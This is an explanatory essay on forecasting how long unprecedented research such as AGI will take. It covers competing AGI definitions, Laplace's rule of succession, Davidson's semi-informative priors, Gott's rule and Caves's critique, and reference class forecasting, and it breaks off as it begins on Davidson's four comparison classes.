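# Forecasting How Long Unprecedented AI Research Will Take

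## What is being estimated when nobody has done the task before?

Forecasting unprecedented research means estimating how long people will need to finish a task that nobody has finished before. Building a commercial fusion power station is one such task. The most discussed is building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* traces this aim to the founding of the AI field at Dartmouth in 1956, so people have been trying for about seventy years.

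Forecasters still disagree about how much longer AGI will take. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years, and a large survey of AI researchers that gives a similar milestone a 50% chance only by 2047. Some of this disagreement is about AI itself and persists among people who use the same definitions and data. Much of the rest arises because the forecasters are estimating different things.

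### Known steps and unknown steps

A builder who has put up forty identical houses can say when the forty-first will be ready. The construction time for a bridge longer than any other is harder to predict, but engineers have sunk foundations and hung cables before, so they can estimate how long each part will take. They may well finish late, but they at least know what work has to be done.

Someone looking for a cure for a disease whose cause is unknown can't list the steps in advance. Most of the work is finding out what the steps are, and what looks like the last step may be followed by several more.

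People disagree about whether AGI is more like the bridge or the cure. If bigger models, more data and more computing power are enough, the steps are mostly known and forecasters have to estimate how fast companies can take them. But if an idea is missing, nobody can schedule its discovery. Davidson warns that anyone who maps out the steps to AGI may be wrong about which steps it requires. In an interview published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists fourteen common mistakes, the first of which is assuming that AI research is just hill-climbing. Hill-climbing is a search method that keeps making small improvements, so it can get stuck where no small change helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

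### Distance, speed and the finishing line

The time a task will take is the remaining distance divided by the speed:

duration = remaining distance ÷ speed

A technician who has 200 samples left to test and tests 10 a week needs 20 weeks to finish. The remaining distance is 200 samples. The completion criterion, the stated condition for counting the task as finished, is that every sample has a result.

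In unprecedented research, the amount of work required and the speed of progress may both be unknown, and errors in the two estimates multiply. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is ten years, but the work could be three times larger or smaller than assumed, and progress could be twice or half as fast. At the extremes, the research would take sixty years or twenty months.

Speed also changes along the way. If D is the remaining distance, in years of work at today's speed, and speed grows continuously at a rate g per year, the duration is ln(1 + gD) ÷ g. With 30 years of work left and growth of 10% a year, the task takes about 14 years. Doubling the distance to 60 years of work adds less than six years. So when speed grows quickly, an error in the estimated distance changes the estimated duration less than one would expect, provided the growth lasts.

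Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the distance to AGI directly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten areas of ability, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

A percentage score can be converted into years only if someone knows how long each percentage point takes. Progress of 30 points in two years is 15 points a year, and at that rate the remaining 43 points would take a little under three years. But this assumes that every point takes the same amount of work, and the scores give reason to doubt that. GPT-5 already had full marks in two areas, where no more points were available. In another, the storage of long-term memories, both models scored zero, so the measured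 rate of progress there was also zero. Newer models have long overtaken both, but fresh scores would present the same difficulty.

The criterion also causes problems. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. One candidate is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

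*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, by Musser, reports that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still fall short of others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need.

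Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether the task is finished, so more test results won't necessarily settle the question. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, such as performance on tasks, replacement of paid labour, a profile of mental abilities, or efficiency at learning new skills. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he then checked each group of definitions against the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based definitions supported the claim. He did the sorting and scoring alone, so the particular verdicts deserve some caution, but the point about disagreement doesn't depend on them.

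Ord thinks the term "AGI" is still useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud, even though they won't be able to say at which step they entered it. This seems right, but the unclear boundary matters more in shorter forecasts. If it is a few years wide, it hardly affects a forecast of forty years but may be the largest source of error in a forecast of three.

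### Why "AGI by year X" is several questions

Forecasters who publish a date usually define the event they are predicting, but readers usually ignore the definition. Davidson's definition is one of the shorter ones. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a longer definition, which also requires the system to be on sale.

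| Source | What the system must do | Cost allowed | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Virtually any cognitive task as well as any human | No more than a human costs | Left out |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task better than human workers, except where being human is itself an advantage | Less than human workers cost | Included, on a plain reading |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Up to five times what a human costs | Left out |

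A system that wrote excellent legal briefs at three times a lawyer's fee, and did as well in every other desk job, would satisfy the last row but fail the other two. A system that did all desk work cheaply but couldn't wire a house would fail only the middle row.

Small changes of wording can matter even more than this. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Some were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. Others were asked about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, regardless of what employers chose to adopt. Yet the answers are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues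 don't know why. Perhaps people pictured physical work when they thought of occupations, or became more cautious because they had first been asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon.

Precise criteria have a different drawback, which is that they may miss what people care about. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, defines AGI by four conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that these are too strict because they include general robotic skills, which a system could lack and still automate a great deal of scientific research. It also argues that they are too loose because they omit carrying out long projects and having new scientific insights, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

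The date in a forecast can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

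### Starting from the task or from others like it

Once the criterion is settled, a forecaster can start in one of two places. The first is the inside view, an estimate based on the steps and obstacles of the particular task. Suppose a laboratory wants to build a battery that can survive 100,000 charges, which nobody has ever made. The chemists list four obstacles, allow six months for each and arrive at two years.

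An outsider ignores the chemistry and looks up twenty earlier projects that attempted a comparable jump in battery life. All twenty began ten years ago, and eight have succeeded. The twenty projects are the reference class, and their success rate, 40% within ten years, is the base rate. An estimate made this way is an outside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the terms "inside view" and "outside view". In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate, which is the prediction one would make knowing only the case's category, and then adjusting for what is special about the case. If the laboratory has an unusually good team, the forecaster raises the estimate somewhat above 40%.

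The weak point is the choice of reference class. Using all battery research might give a much higher base rate, while using only attempts at record-breaking batteries might give a much lower one. Davidson deliberately used several classes for AGI, some of which suggest high probabilities and others low ones.

The outsider can also go wrong in a less obvious way. Say the eight successful projects took six years on average. It would be natural to conclude that such projects take six years, but twelve laboratories have worked for ten years and have nothing to show yet. Their durations are unknown, except that each is longer than ten years. Statisticians call this censoring, and leaving such cases out makes research look quicker than it is. (Kahneman had a real example: about 40% of the teams comparable to his own textbook project never finished at all.)

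One remedy is to count years of effort. The successful projects used 8 × 6 = 48 project-years and the others used 12 × 10 = 120, for a total of 168. Eight successes in 168 project-years is a little under 5% per year. This is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a task is completed if it has not been completed yet. If the rate stays constant, the average project will take about 21 years, more than three times the six-year average of the successful projects. In real research, the rate may rise as knowledge accumulates or fall as people use up the easy ideas.

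### Most likely year, median and mean

A hazard rate gives a spread of possible dates, but people want a single one. At a constant rate of 5% a year, the most likely year for success (the mode) is the first, because success in any later year requires failure in all the years before it. The median, the point by which the chance of success reaches 50%, falls in the fourteenth year. The mean, the average over all possible outcomes, is 20 years. There is a 10% chance that the task remains unfinished after 45 years.

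So a forecaster with one consistent opinion could truthfully name year one, year fourteen or year twenty. The three differ because a task can't finish sooner than now but can finish very late, which gives the distribution a long right tail. The mean is the most sensitive. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the task is impossible, the mean is no longer finite, while the median only moves to the sixteenth year. Some forecasters avoid this problem by adding a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, asked for a year on the assumption that most of its panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100.

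Real AGI forecasts have the same lopsided form. Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI early. Kokotajlo estimated when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his central 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord complains that almost everyone who hears "four years" takes it to mean between three and five.

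Confusing the mode with the median can also make forecasters appear to have changed their minds when they haven't. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was their most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Newspapers then compared 2027 with newer figures based on medians. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this mistake.

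### The methods

Forecasters use five kinds of method. The first is to estimate the chance of success in each future year from how many years people have already tried and failed. The second is to look up how long comparable projects took. The third is to survey the researchers who do the work, sometimes along with practised forecasters. The fourth is to extend the trend in a steadily growing quantity, such as the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, to the level that would count as finished. The fifth is to calculate how much computing power the task would require and when someone will be able to afford it.

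## What does the lack of success so far tell us?

People have tried to build AGI since 1956, and by the stricter definitions they haven't succeeded. The simplest forecasting method uses only that fact.

Dividing past successes by attempts is a poor way to estimate the chance of AGI next year. For the years from 1956 to 2020 it gives 0 ÷ 64, and the estimate would stay at zero until the year someone built AGI. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace met the same problem when he asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. After three sunrises, simple division gives 100%, which is too confident. His rule of succession adds two imaginary observations before the counting starts, one success and one failure. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 1 ÷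 (N + 2).

The imaginary observations aren't arbitrary. Suppose every year has the same chance p of success, nobody knows what p is, and every value between 0 and 1 looks equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. The average of this over all values of p is 1 ÷ (N + 1). In the same way, the average chance of N + k failures in a row is 1 ÷ (N + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of k more failures for someone who has already seen N. Subtracting that from one gives the chance of success within the next k years:

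k ÷ (N + k + 1)

Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. By the end of 2020, 64 years of research had failed to produce AGI, so the rule gives a chance of 16 ÷ 81, or about 20%, that it arrives in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

### The hidden even bet

Davidson worked out this figure mainly to show what is wrong with it. In 1956, before any failures, the rule with N = 0 and k = 1 would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance (10 ÷ 11) in the first ten years. People could have known even then that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

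The answer also depends on how long we assume an attempt lasts. The chance of success in the first decade is 91% if an attempt lasts a year, 83% if it lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month. The facts about AI are the same in each case, but the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success however long it lasts.

Sixty-four years of failure remove only some of this early optimism. Under Laplace's rule, the failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But projects like this usually take a long time, which is a second reason for doubt, and leaving it out makes the forecast too high in 2020 as well as in 1956.

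### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept Laplace's method but made four of its hidden assumptions adjustable. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success assigned to the first year of serious effort. Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2. If it is 1/X instead, and the forecaster still adds one imaginary success (Davidson calls it a virtual success), the chance of success within the next k years becomes:

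k ÷ (X + N + k − 1)

Setting X = 2 gives Laplace's rule. The chance of success within the first X − 1 years is exactly 50%, which makes X fairly intuitive. Davidson compared AGI with several groups of past projects and chose X = 300. So in 1956 he would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years and a 25% chance within 100. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. With X = 100 it is 9%, and with X = 1,000 it is 1.5%.

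The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the final answer. Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300, or a third of one percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise clear guide to the method, gives it as 4%, which is actually his probability of AGI by 2036 when each trial is a calendar year. A first-trial probability of 4% would have given a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

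The formula also shows that the failures matter little to someone who expected the task to be hard. With X = 300, the chance of success within 16 years is 5.1% before any failures and 4.2% after 64. The change is small because someone who expected the work to take centuries isn't surprised when it takes more than 64 years. An optimist who started with X = 10 should be very surprised, and the same 64 failures cut the forecast from 64% to 18%.

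This counts against a popular argument for scepticism, that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long and failed. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must do so mainly because they already considered AGI extremely hard before research began. The failures are much better evidence against the view that AGI would come quickly.

The fewer virtual successes (v) a forecast starts with, the more each failure lowers it. If the starting chance of success per year is 1/X, the chance of success in the next year after N failures is 1 ÷ (X + N ÷ v). For example, after 50 failures, a starting chance of 1/100 falls to 1/105 with v = 10, 1/150 with v = 1, and 1/600 with v = 0.1.

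Davidson thinks both extremes are unreasonable. If the yearly chance is 1/100, fifty failures are unsurprising, so they shouldn't cut the estimate to a sixth. But a hundred failures would happen only about 37% of the time, so they should lower the estimate further than the 1/110 that v = 10 gives. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. For X = 300 the choice hardly matters, since lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the 2036 forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

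**When to start counting.** The count could start in 5000 BC, since people have arguably wanted to automate their work since the first cities. Early years should then count for less than modern ones, because people in the Bronze Age did little that could be called an attempt at AGI. Counting every year equally adds almost 7,000 failures and lowers the forecast to 0.2%. When Davidson instead weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as about 139 modern years, and the forecast was 3.1%.

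A later start date raises the forecast. Davidson also tried 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as the human brain has, by one estimate. This raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8% for X = 300, but from 12% to 19% for X = 50, because leaving out 44 years of failure makes more difference when the initial estimate is more optimistic.

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should presumably count for more than a year in which ten do. So in a second version, Davidson defined an attempt as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He used percentages because he didn't know even roughly how much work AGI would take, and going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 seemed about as likely to succeed as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

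He then set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. AI research has grown at about 11% a year, judging by published papers, so each calendar year of it counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. That makes about 159 failures by 2020 and 40 further attempts by 2036, which gives a forecast of 40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. The forecast only doubles, rather than rising two and a half times, because faster growth adds past failures as well as future attempts.

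The third version defines an attempt as a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system to date. To compare computation with research effort, Davidson used an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Research effort had roughly doubled over that time, so he treated one doubling of effort as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and the largest training run to cost somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. Averaging the result with some cruder estimates based on brains and evolution gave 15%.

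Here are his results for the chance of AGI by 2036, where the low, central and high columns use X = 1,000, 300 and 100:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central and high figures for computation already include some weight on a late start, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

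To combine the versions, Davidson gave each a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He says he chose these weights by intuition. He then shifted weight towards the versions under which the failures up to 2020 were least surprising. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. More pessimistic inputs lowered the 2036 figure to 1%, and more optimistic ones raised it to 18%.

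Including the possibility that AGI can't be built can leave a more optimistic person with a lower forecast. Suppose two people both start with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. One uses X = 100 and ends up with a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036. The other is far more optimistic and uses X = 10, but ends up with 5.9%. The optimist expected AGI to have arrived long ago if it was possible at all, so after 64 failures they are 67% sure that it isn't.

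### The same sums at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years of failure, leaving 10 until the end of 2036. Laplace's rule then gives 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. Davidson's calendar version gives 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%. Both have fallen by the same proportion, only because the deadline is closer.

It's more revealing to compare forecasts that cover the same number of years. The calendar version gave a 4.22% chance of AGI within 16 years at the end of 2020, and gives 4.16% at the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in the next year has fallen from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

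Much has happened in between, including the jump in test scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The calendar version counts those six years as six more failures, just as it would if steady research had got nowhere.

Davidson deliberately left out what AI research has achieved. He asked what a person should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly note on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He meant the answer as a starting point, to be adjusted for everything the isolated person doesn't know. He calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2036 in his combined forecast would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The versions based on researchers and computation also change when effort grows faster, but no version takes into account what that effort achieves.

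For some tasks this does no harm. A search for a proof may show no sign of progress until it succeeds, so an outsider has little besides the count of failures to go on. Davidson says the method isn't worth using when progress is steady and measurable, as it was for the number of transistors on a chip, or when better information is available, such as an announced release date for a phone. AI in 2026 is somewhere in between. People disagree about how to measure its progress, but almost everyone thinks there has been some, so 2.6% is a poor final forecast even for someone who accepts every assumption behind it.

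### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

An even simpler method turns elapsed time into a forecast. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes Gott's account, in which he reasons that because there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over, and its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. So Gott gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down 20 years later.

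Under Gott's rule, the chance that something will last at least another Y times its current age is 1 ÷ (1 + Y). With Y = 1 the chance is one half, so the median remaining time equals the elapsed time. After seventy years without AGI, the rule gives a median of seventy more years, which puts the median arrival date at 2096. The 95% interval for the remaining time runs from under two years to 2,730 years.

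The chance that the wait ends within ten years is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%, very close to the 12.3% from Laplace's rule. The two figures are close because both can be derived by assuming that the hazard rate is constant but unknown.

Suppose first that the hazard rate h is known. Then the elapsed time is irrelevant, and the chance of waiting at least another s years is e^(−hs) whether the search began yesterday or a century ago. Now suppose that h is unknown and that all values look equally likely at the start. After t years without success, high values have become implausible, and the weight on each value is proportional to e^(−ht). Averaging e^(−hs) with these weights gives:

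chance of waiting at least s more years = t ÷ (t + s)

This is one half when s = t, which is Gott's rule. The average hazard rate is 1/t, so after seventy years it is 1 in 70 per year. The true hazard rate is constant in this derivation. The average falls because each year without success gives the forecaster more evidence that the task was hard from the start.

People call this pattern, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue, the Lindy effect. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might persist, defines it using the mean, so that the expected remaining life of something that doesn't wear out is proportional to its age. Gott's rule instead sets the median remaining time equal to the elapsed time, and its mean is infinite because very long waits are too likely. If the *mean* remaining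 time equals the elapsed time, the chance of waiting at least s more years is the square of t ÷ (t + s), and the median is only about 41% of the elapsed time, or 29 years for AGI. So "it has taken seventy years, so expect another seventy" could imply a median of 2096 or 2055, depending on whether "expect" refers to the median or the mean.

Davidson distrusts this reasoning for the same reason he distrusts Laplace's rule. A new building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do. With his preferred X = 300, the median remaining time after N failures is X + N − 1 years, or 369 years at the end of 2026. His formula approaches Gott's rule only once the failures greatly outnumber X, when the original expectation hardly matters.

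### Caves against Gott

The physicist Carlton Caves has a more basic objection. Gott's rule implies that a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday has a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Nobody should believe this, and Caves wanted to know where the argument goes wrong.

He argues that Gott's reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know the age of the thing they are looking at. A visitor who came across the Wall without knowing when it was built could fairly say that they had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its life. But Gott knew that it was eight years old, which made the randomness of his visit irrelevant. He should have taken his prior beliefs about how long such walls last, ruled out every lifespan under eight years, and scaled up the probabilities of the rest.

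That procedure gives Gott's rule only if the prior probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T², as it is with the unknown constant hazard rate above. This prior is right for someone who can't identify any natural time scale for what they are forecasting. Human lives have an obvious one, the typical lifespan, which Gott's rule doesn't use.

Gott conceded that his rule fails for an atom with a known rate of decay, but replied that it holds when the rate is unknown. Caves then offered him a bet. He collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves bet $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, so by his own rule Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. His reasons were that he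 didn't do bets and that the rule applied to a dog drawn at random from the whole list. Caves (2008) points out in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the dog's age is unknown in that version of the rule, and that it can't be used to predict anything about a particular dog.

Another of his examples is closer to research because it involves people repeatedly trying and failing. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs baseball team hadn't won the World Series for 99 years. Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of going at least another 99 without a title. But there were 30 teams, and if each had an equal chance every year, the probability of another drought that long was 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. One title doesn't prove much, but the example shows that a long run of failure can tell us little when we have independent information about the hazard rate.

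Caves still calls the rule the best bet when no time scale can be found, but he thinks such cases are rare where human institutions are involved. AGI may be closer to such a case than dogs or baseball teams are. It has candidate time scales, such as the length of a research career or the time computing power takes to double, but nobody knows how many careers or doublings AGI requires. With X, Davidson tries to supply the missing scale from outside.

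### When a long wait means the end is near

All of these calculations assume that the hazard rate is constant, so a longer wait can only suggest that success is further away. For many things, a longer wait is instead a sign that the end is closer. *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law* (Richmond and Roehner, 2015) reports that the human death rate doubles about every ten years after the age of 35. A ninety-year-old can therefore expect fewer further years than a forty-year-old, which is the opposite of the Lindy effect.

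Research can behave this way if it consists of steps that people must finish in order. Suppose a task has two such steps, each with a 10% chance of completion in any year that someone works on it, and nobody can finish both in the same year. The chance of completing the whole task is zero in the first year and 1% in the second. If the task is still unfinished by then, the chance is 5% in the tenth year and 8.5% in the fifty-first. It keeps climbing towards 10%, because the longer the task has gone unfinished, the more likely it is that only the last step remains.

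This example assumes that the difficulty of each step is known. When it isn't, the two effects work against each other. Davidson simulated a project with ten steps of unknown difficulty and found that the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. It is low in the early decades because there hasn't been time to finish all the steps, and it rises as finishing them becomes a real possibility. If the project still hasn't succeeded after a very long time, the most likely explanation is that at least one step is extremely hard.

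Davidson found that splitting AGI into parts slightly raises the estimated chance of reaching it by 2036, though one might expect the split to make AGI look further away. He assumed that the parts are independent and that researchers must complete all of them, and he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. Having several parts makes success in the 1950s and 1960s very unlikely, so more of the fixed 25% falls in later decades.

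This result depends on not knowing how many parts are already finished. Suppose a forecaster knows how many are left and gives each one Laplace's generous 50% chance of being finished in its first year. As seen from 2020, the chance of finishing by 2036 is then 20% with one part left, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. The calculation treats the parts as completely unrelated, which Davidson considers a strong assumption. Under it, having finished 997 of 1,000 parts would not raise the estimated chance of finishing the last three.

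How seventy years without AGI should affect a forecast therefore depends on what one thinks remains to be done. If AGI takes a long series of steps and most of them are complete, the hazard rate should be rising. But someone who thinks it depends on a crucial idea that people have been looking for since 1956 should lower their estimate of the hazard rate with each year that the search fails. Choosing between these views requires looking at what the research has produced, because both are consistent with the same number of failures.

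### What was the first attempt?

A common objection to Davidson's method is that the "first trial" of AGI is meaningless. Ancient Greek craftsmen could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries with no chance of success, because they lacked the materials and knew almost nothing about electricity. By the time Thomas Edison was testing filaments, each test had some chance of success. But nobody could have named the year in which success became possible, and it makes little sense to estimate the odds of the first trial and apply them to every later one. If AGI is like this, a year of research in 1957 wasn't a trial in the same sense as a year of research in 2026.

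Davidson accepts that it is unrealistic to treat research as a series of identical attempts. Part of his answer is that a forecaster can start counting later, say in 1966 if the first ten years were hopeless, or use a multi-step version of the model, which makes early success very unlikely. He finds that after 20 to 50 years of research, the multi-step versions give yearly chances of success within a factor of two of the simple version's.

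His more important answer is that the method doesn't need attempts at all. A forecaster can start with a belief about the total time AGI will take, such as a 25% chance that it takes less than a hundred years, and choose the curve that fits. The first-trial probability is then a number that sets the height of the curve. This also solves the problem of how to divide time into trials. If the forecaster counts in months rather than years, the curve with a 25% chance in the first hundred years has X = 3,589 instead of 300. With 768 failures by the end of 2020 and 192 months to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is still 4.2%.

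This seems a good answer to the charge of meaninglessness, but the curve may have the wrong shape. It is always highest at the start and then declines, so it can't represent a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 and probably not before. Davidson thinks that nobody in 1956 could have had good grounds for such a belief, and that any reasonable curve with the same 25% would change his result for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He admits that his argument for this isn't conclusive. Anyone who believes that AGI was impossible until computers reached a certain power, and became likely soon afterwards, will reject it, because on that view nearly all of the failures happened before success was possible.

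Even if Davidson is right about the shape, a factor of two is small compared with the effect of X, which moves the calendar forecast from 1.5% to 9% within the range he considers reasonable. X describes what someone should have believed before there were any failures, so we have to estimate it from the record of other projects, not from the failures themselves.

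## Which finished projects are a fair comparison?

In the 1970s, Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down how much longer a full draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. Fox's own guess had been in the same range as the others, but he now said that about 40% of such teams had never finished, and that none of the others he could remember had taken less than seven more years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest and no school ever used the book.

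Fox already knew about the other teams but hadn't thought to use that knowledge when he made his guess. Reference class forecasting is a procedure for making sure people use such knowledge. It has four steps, and Fox's answers supply most of the information required.

The forecaster first chooses a class, here teams that wrote a new curriculum from scratch, then finds how long all the teams in it took, including how many never finished. In this class, 40% never finished. If the other teams' finishing times were spread evenly between seven and ten years, 20% of all teams finished within eight years, 40% within nine and 60% within ten. The median for all teams is then nine and a half years, a year longer than the average for the teams that finished.

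The forecaster then asks where the present case belongs in that distribution. Fox's rating put the team a little on the slow side. The last step is to adjust for what is special about the case. Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1979 that the size of this adjustment should depend on how well such knowledge has predicted results before. Suppose the successful teams needed 8.5 more years on average, the present team guesses two, and guesses of this kind have deserved about a fifth of the weight. The forecaster should then move a fifth of the way from 8.5 towards 2, which gives 7.2 years. This forecast assumes that the team finishes, so the forecaster has to state the 40% chance of failure separately. People who don't consider how well such guesses have done before usually adjust much too far, because the details of their own project are vivid to them.

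### The record for large projects

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has collected the results of more than 16,000 large projects. He and the journalist Dan Gardner published average cost overruns by type of project in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). The figures allow for inflation, and a few of them are enough to show how much the types differ:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share with an overrun of 50% or more | Average overrun in that share |
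|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 186% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 200% |

Dams and IT projects have almost the same average overrun, but the overruns are distributed differently. The worst 18% of IT projects cost about five and a half times their budgets. Those overruns alone would put the average above its actual level, so the other 82% must have averaged roughly 9% under budget. Dams outside their own worst group averaged about 10% over. Someone who had worked on four or five ordinary IT projects could therefore reasonably conclude that the industry's budgets are sound, because they, like most people, had never experienced one of the extreme overruns.

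A planner who has the full distribution of past overruns can choose a budget to match the risk. A government willing to accept a one in five chance of overspending adds to its estimate the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within. Britain's Department for Transport adopted this approach in 2004.

There is some evidence that reference class forecasting improves accuracy. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested it on 56 projects, mostly in construction, against two standard techniques, one that simulates each project's tasks many times and one that extrapolates from its progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and duration. Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a forecasting tournament on world politics funded by American intelligence agencies. Forecasters who had a short training session, which included the use of comparison classes, beat untrained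 ones by 6% to 11%. Forecasts whose explanations mentioned a comparison class also tended to be better.

These gains are modest, and they come from cases that are fairly easy to forecast. The tournament questions mostly resolved within a year, and a builder planning a road has thousands of finished roads to compare it with. Flyvbjerg's figures also measure overruns against a budget that somebody was able to draw up. A research task that nobody has completed has no such budget, and it isn't obvious which finished tasks are like it.

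### Four classes for AGI

Davidson used four such classes to set the first-trial probability, the starting chance of success per year that his formula turns into a forecast.

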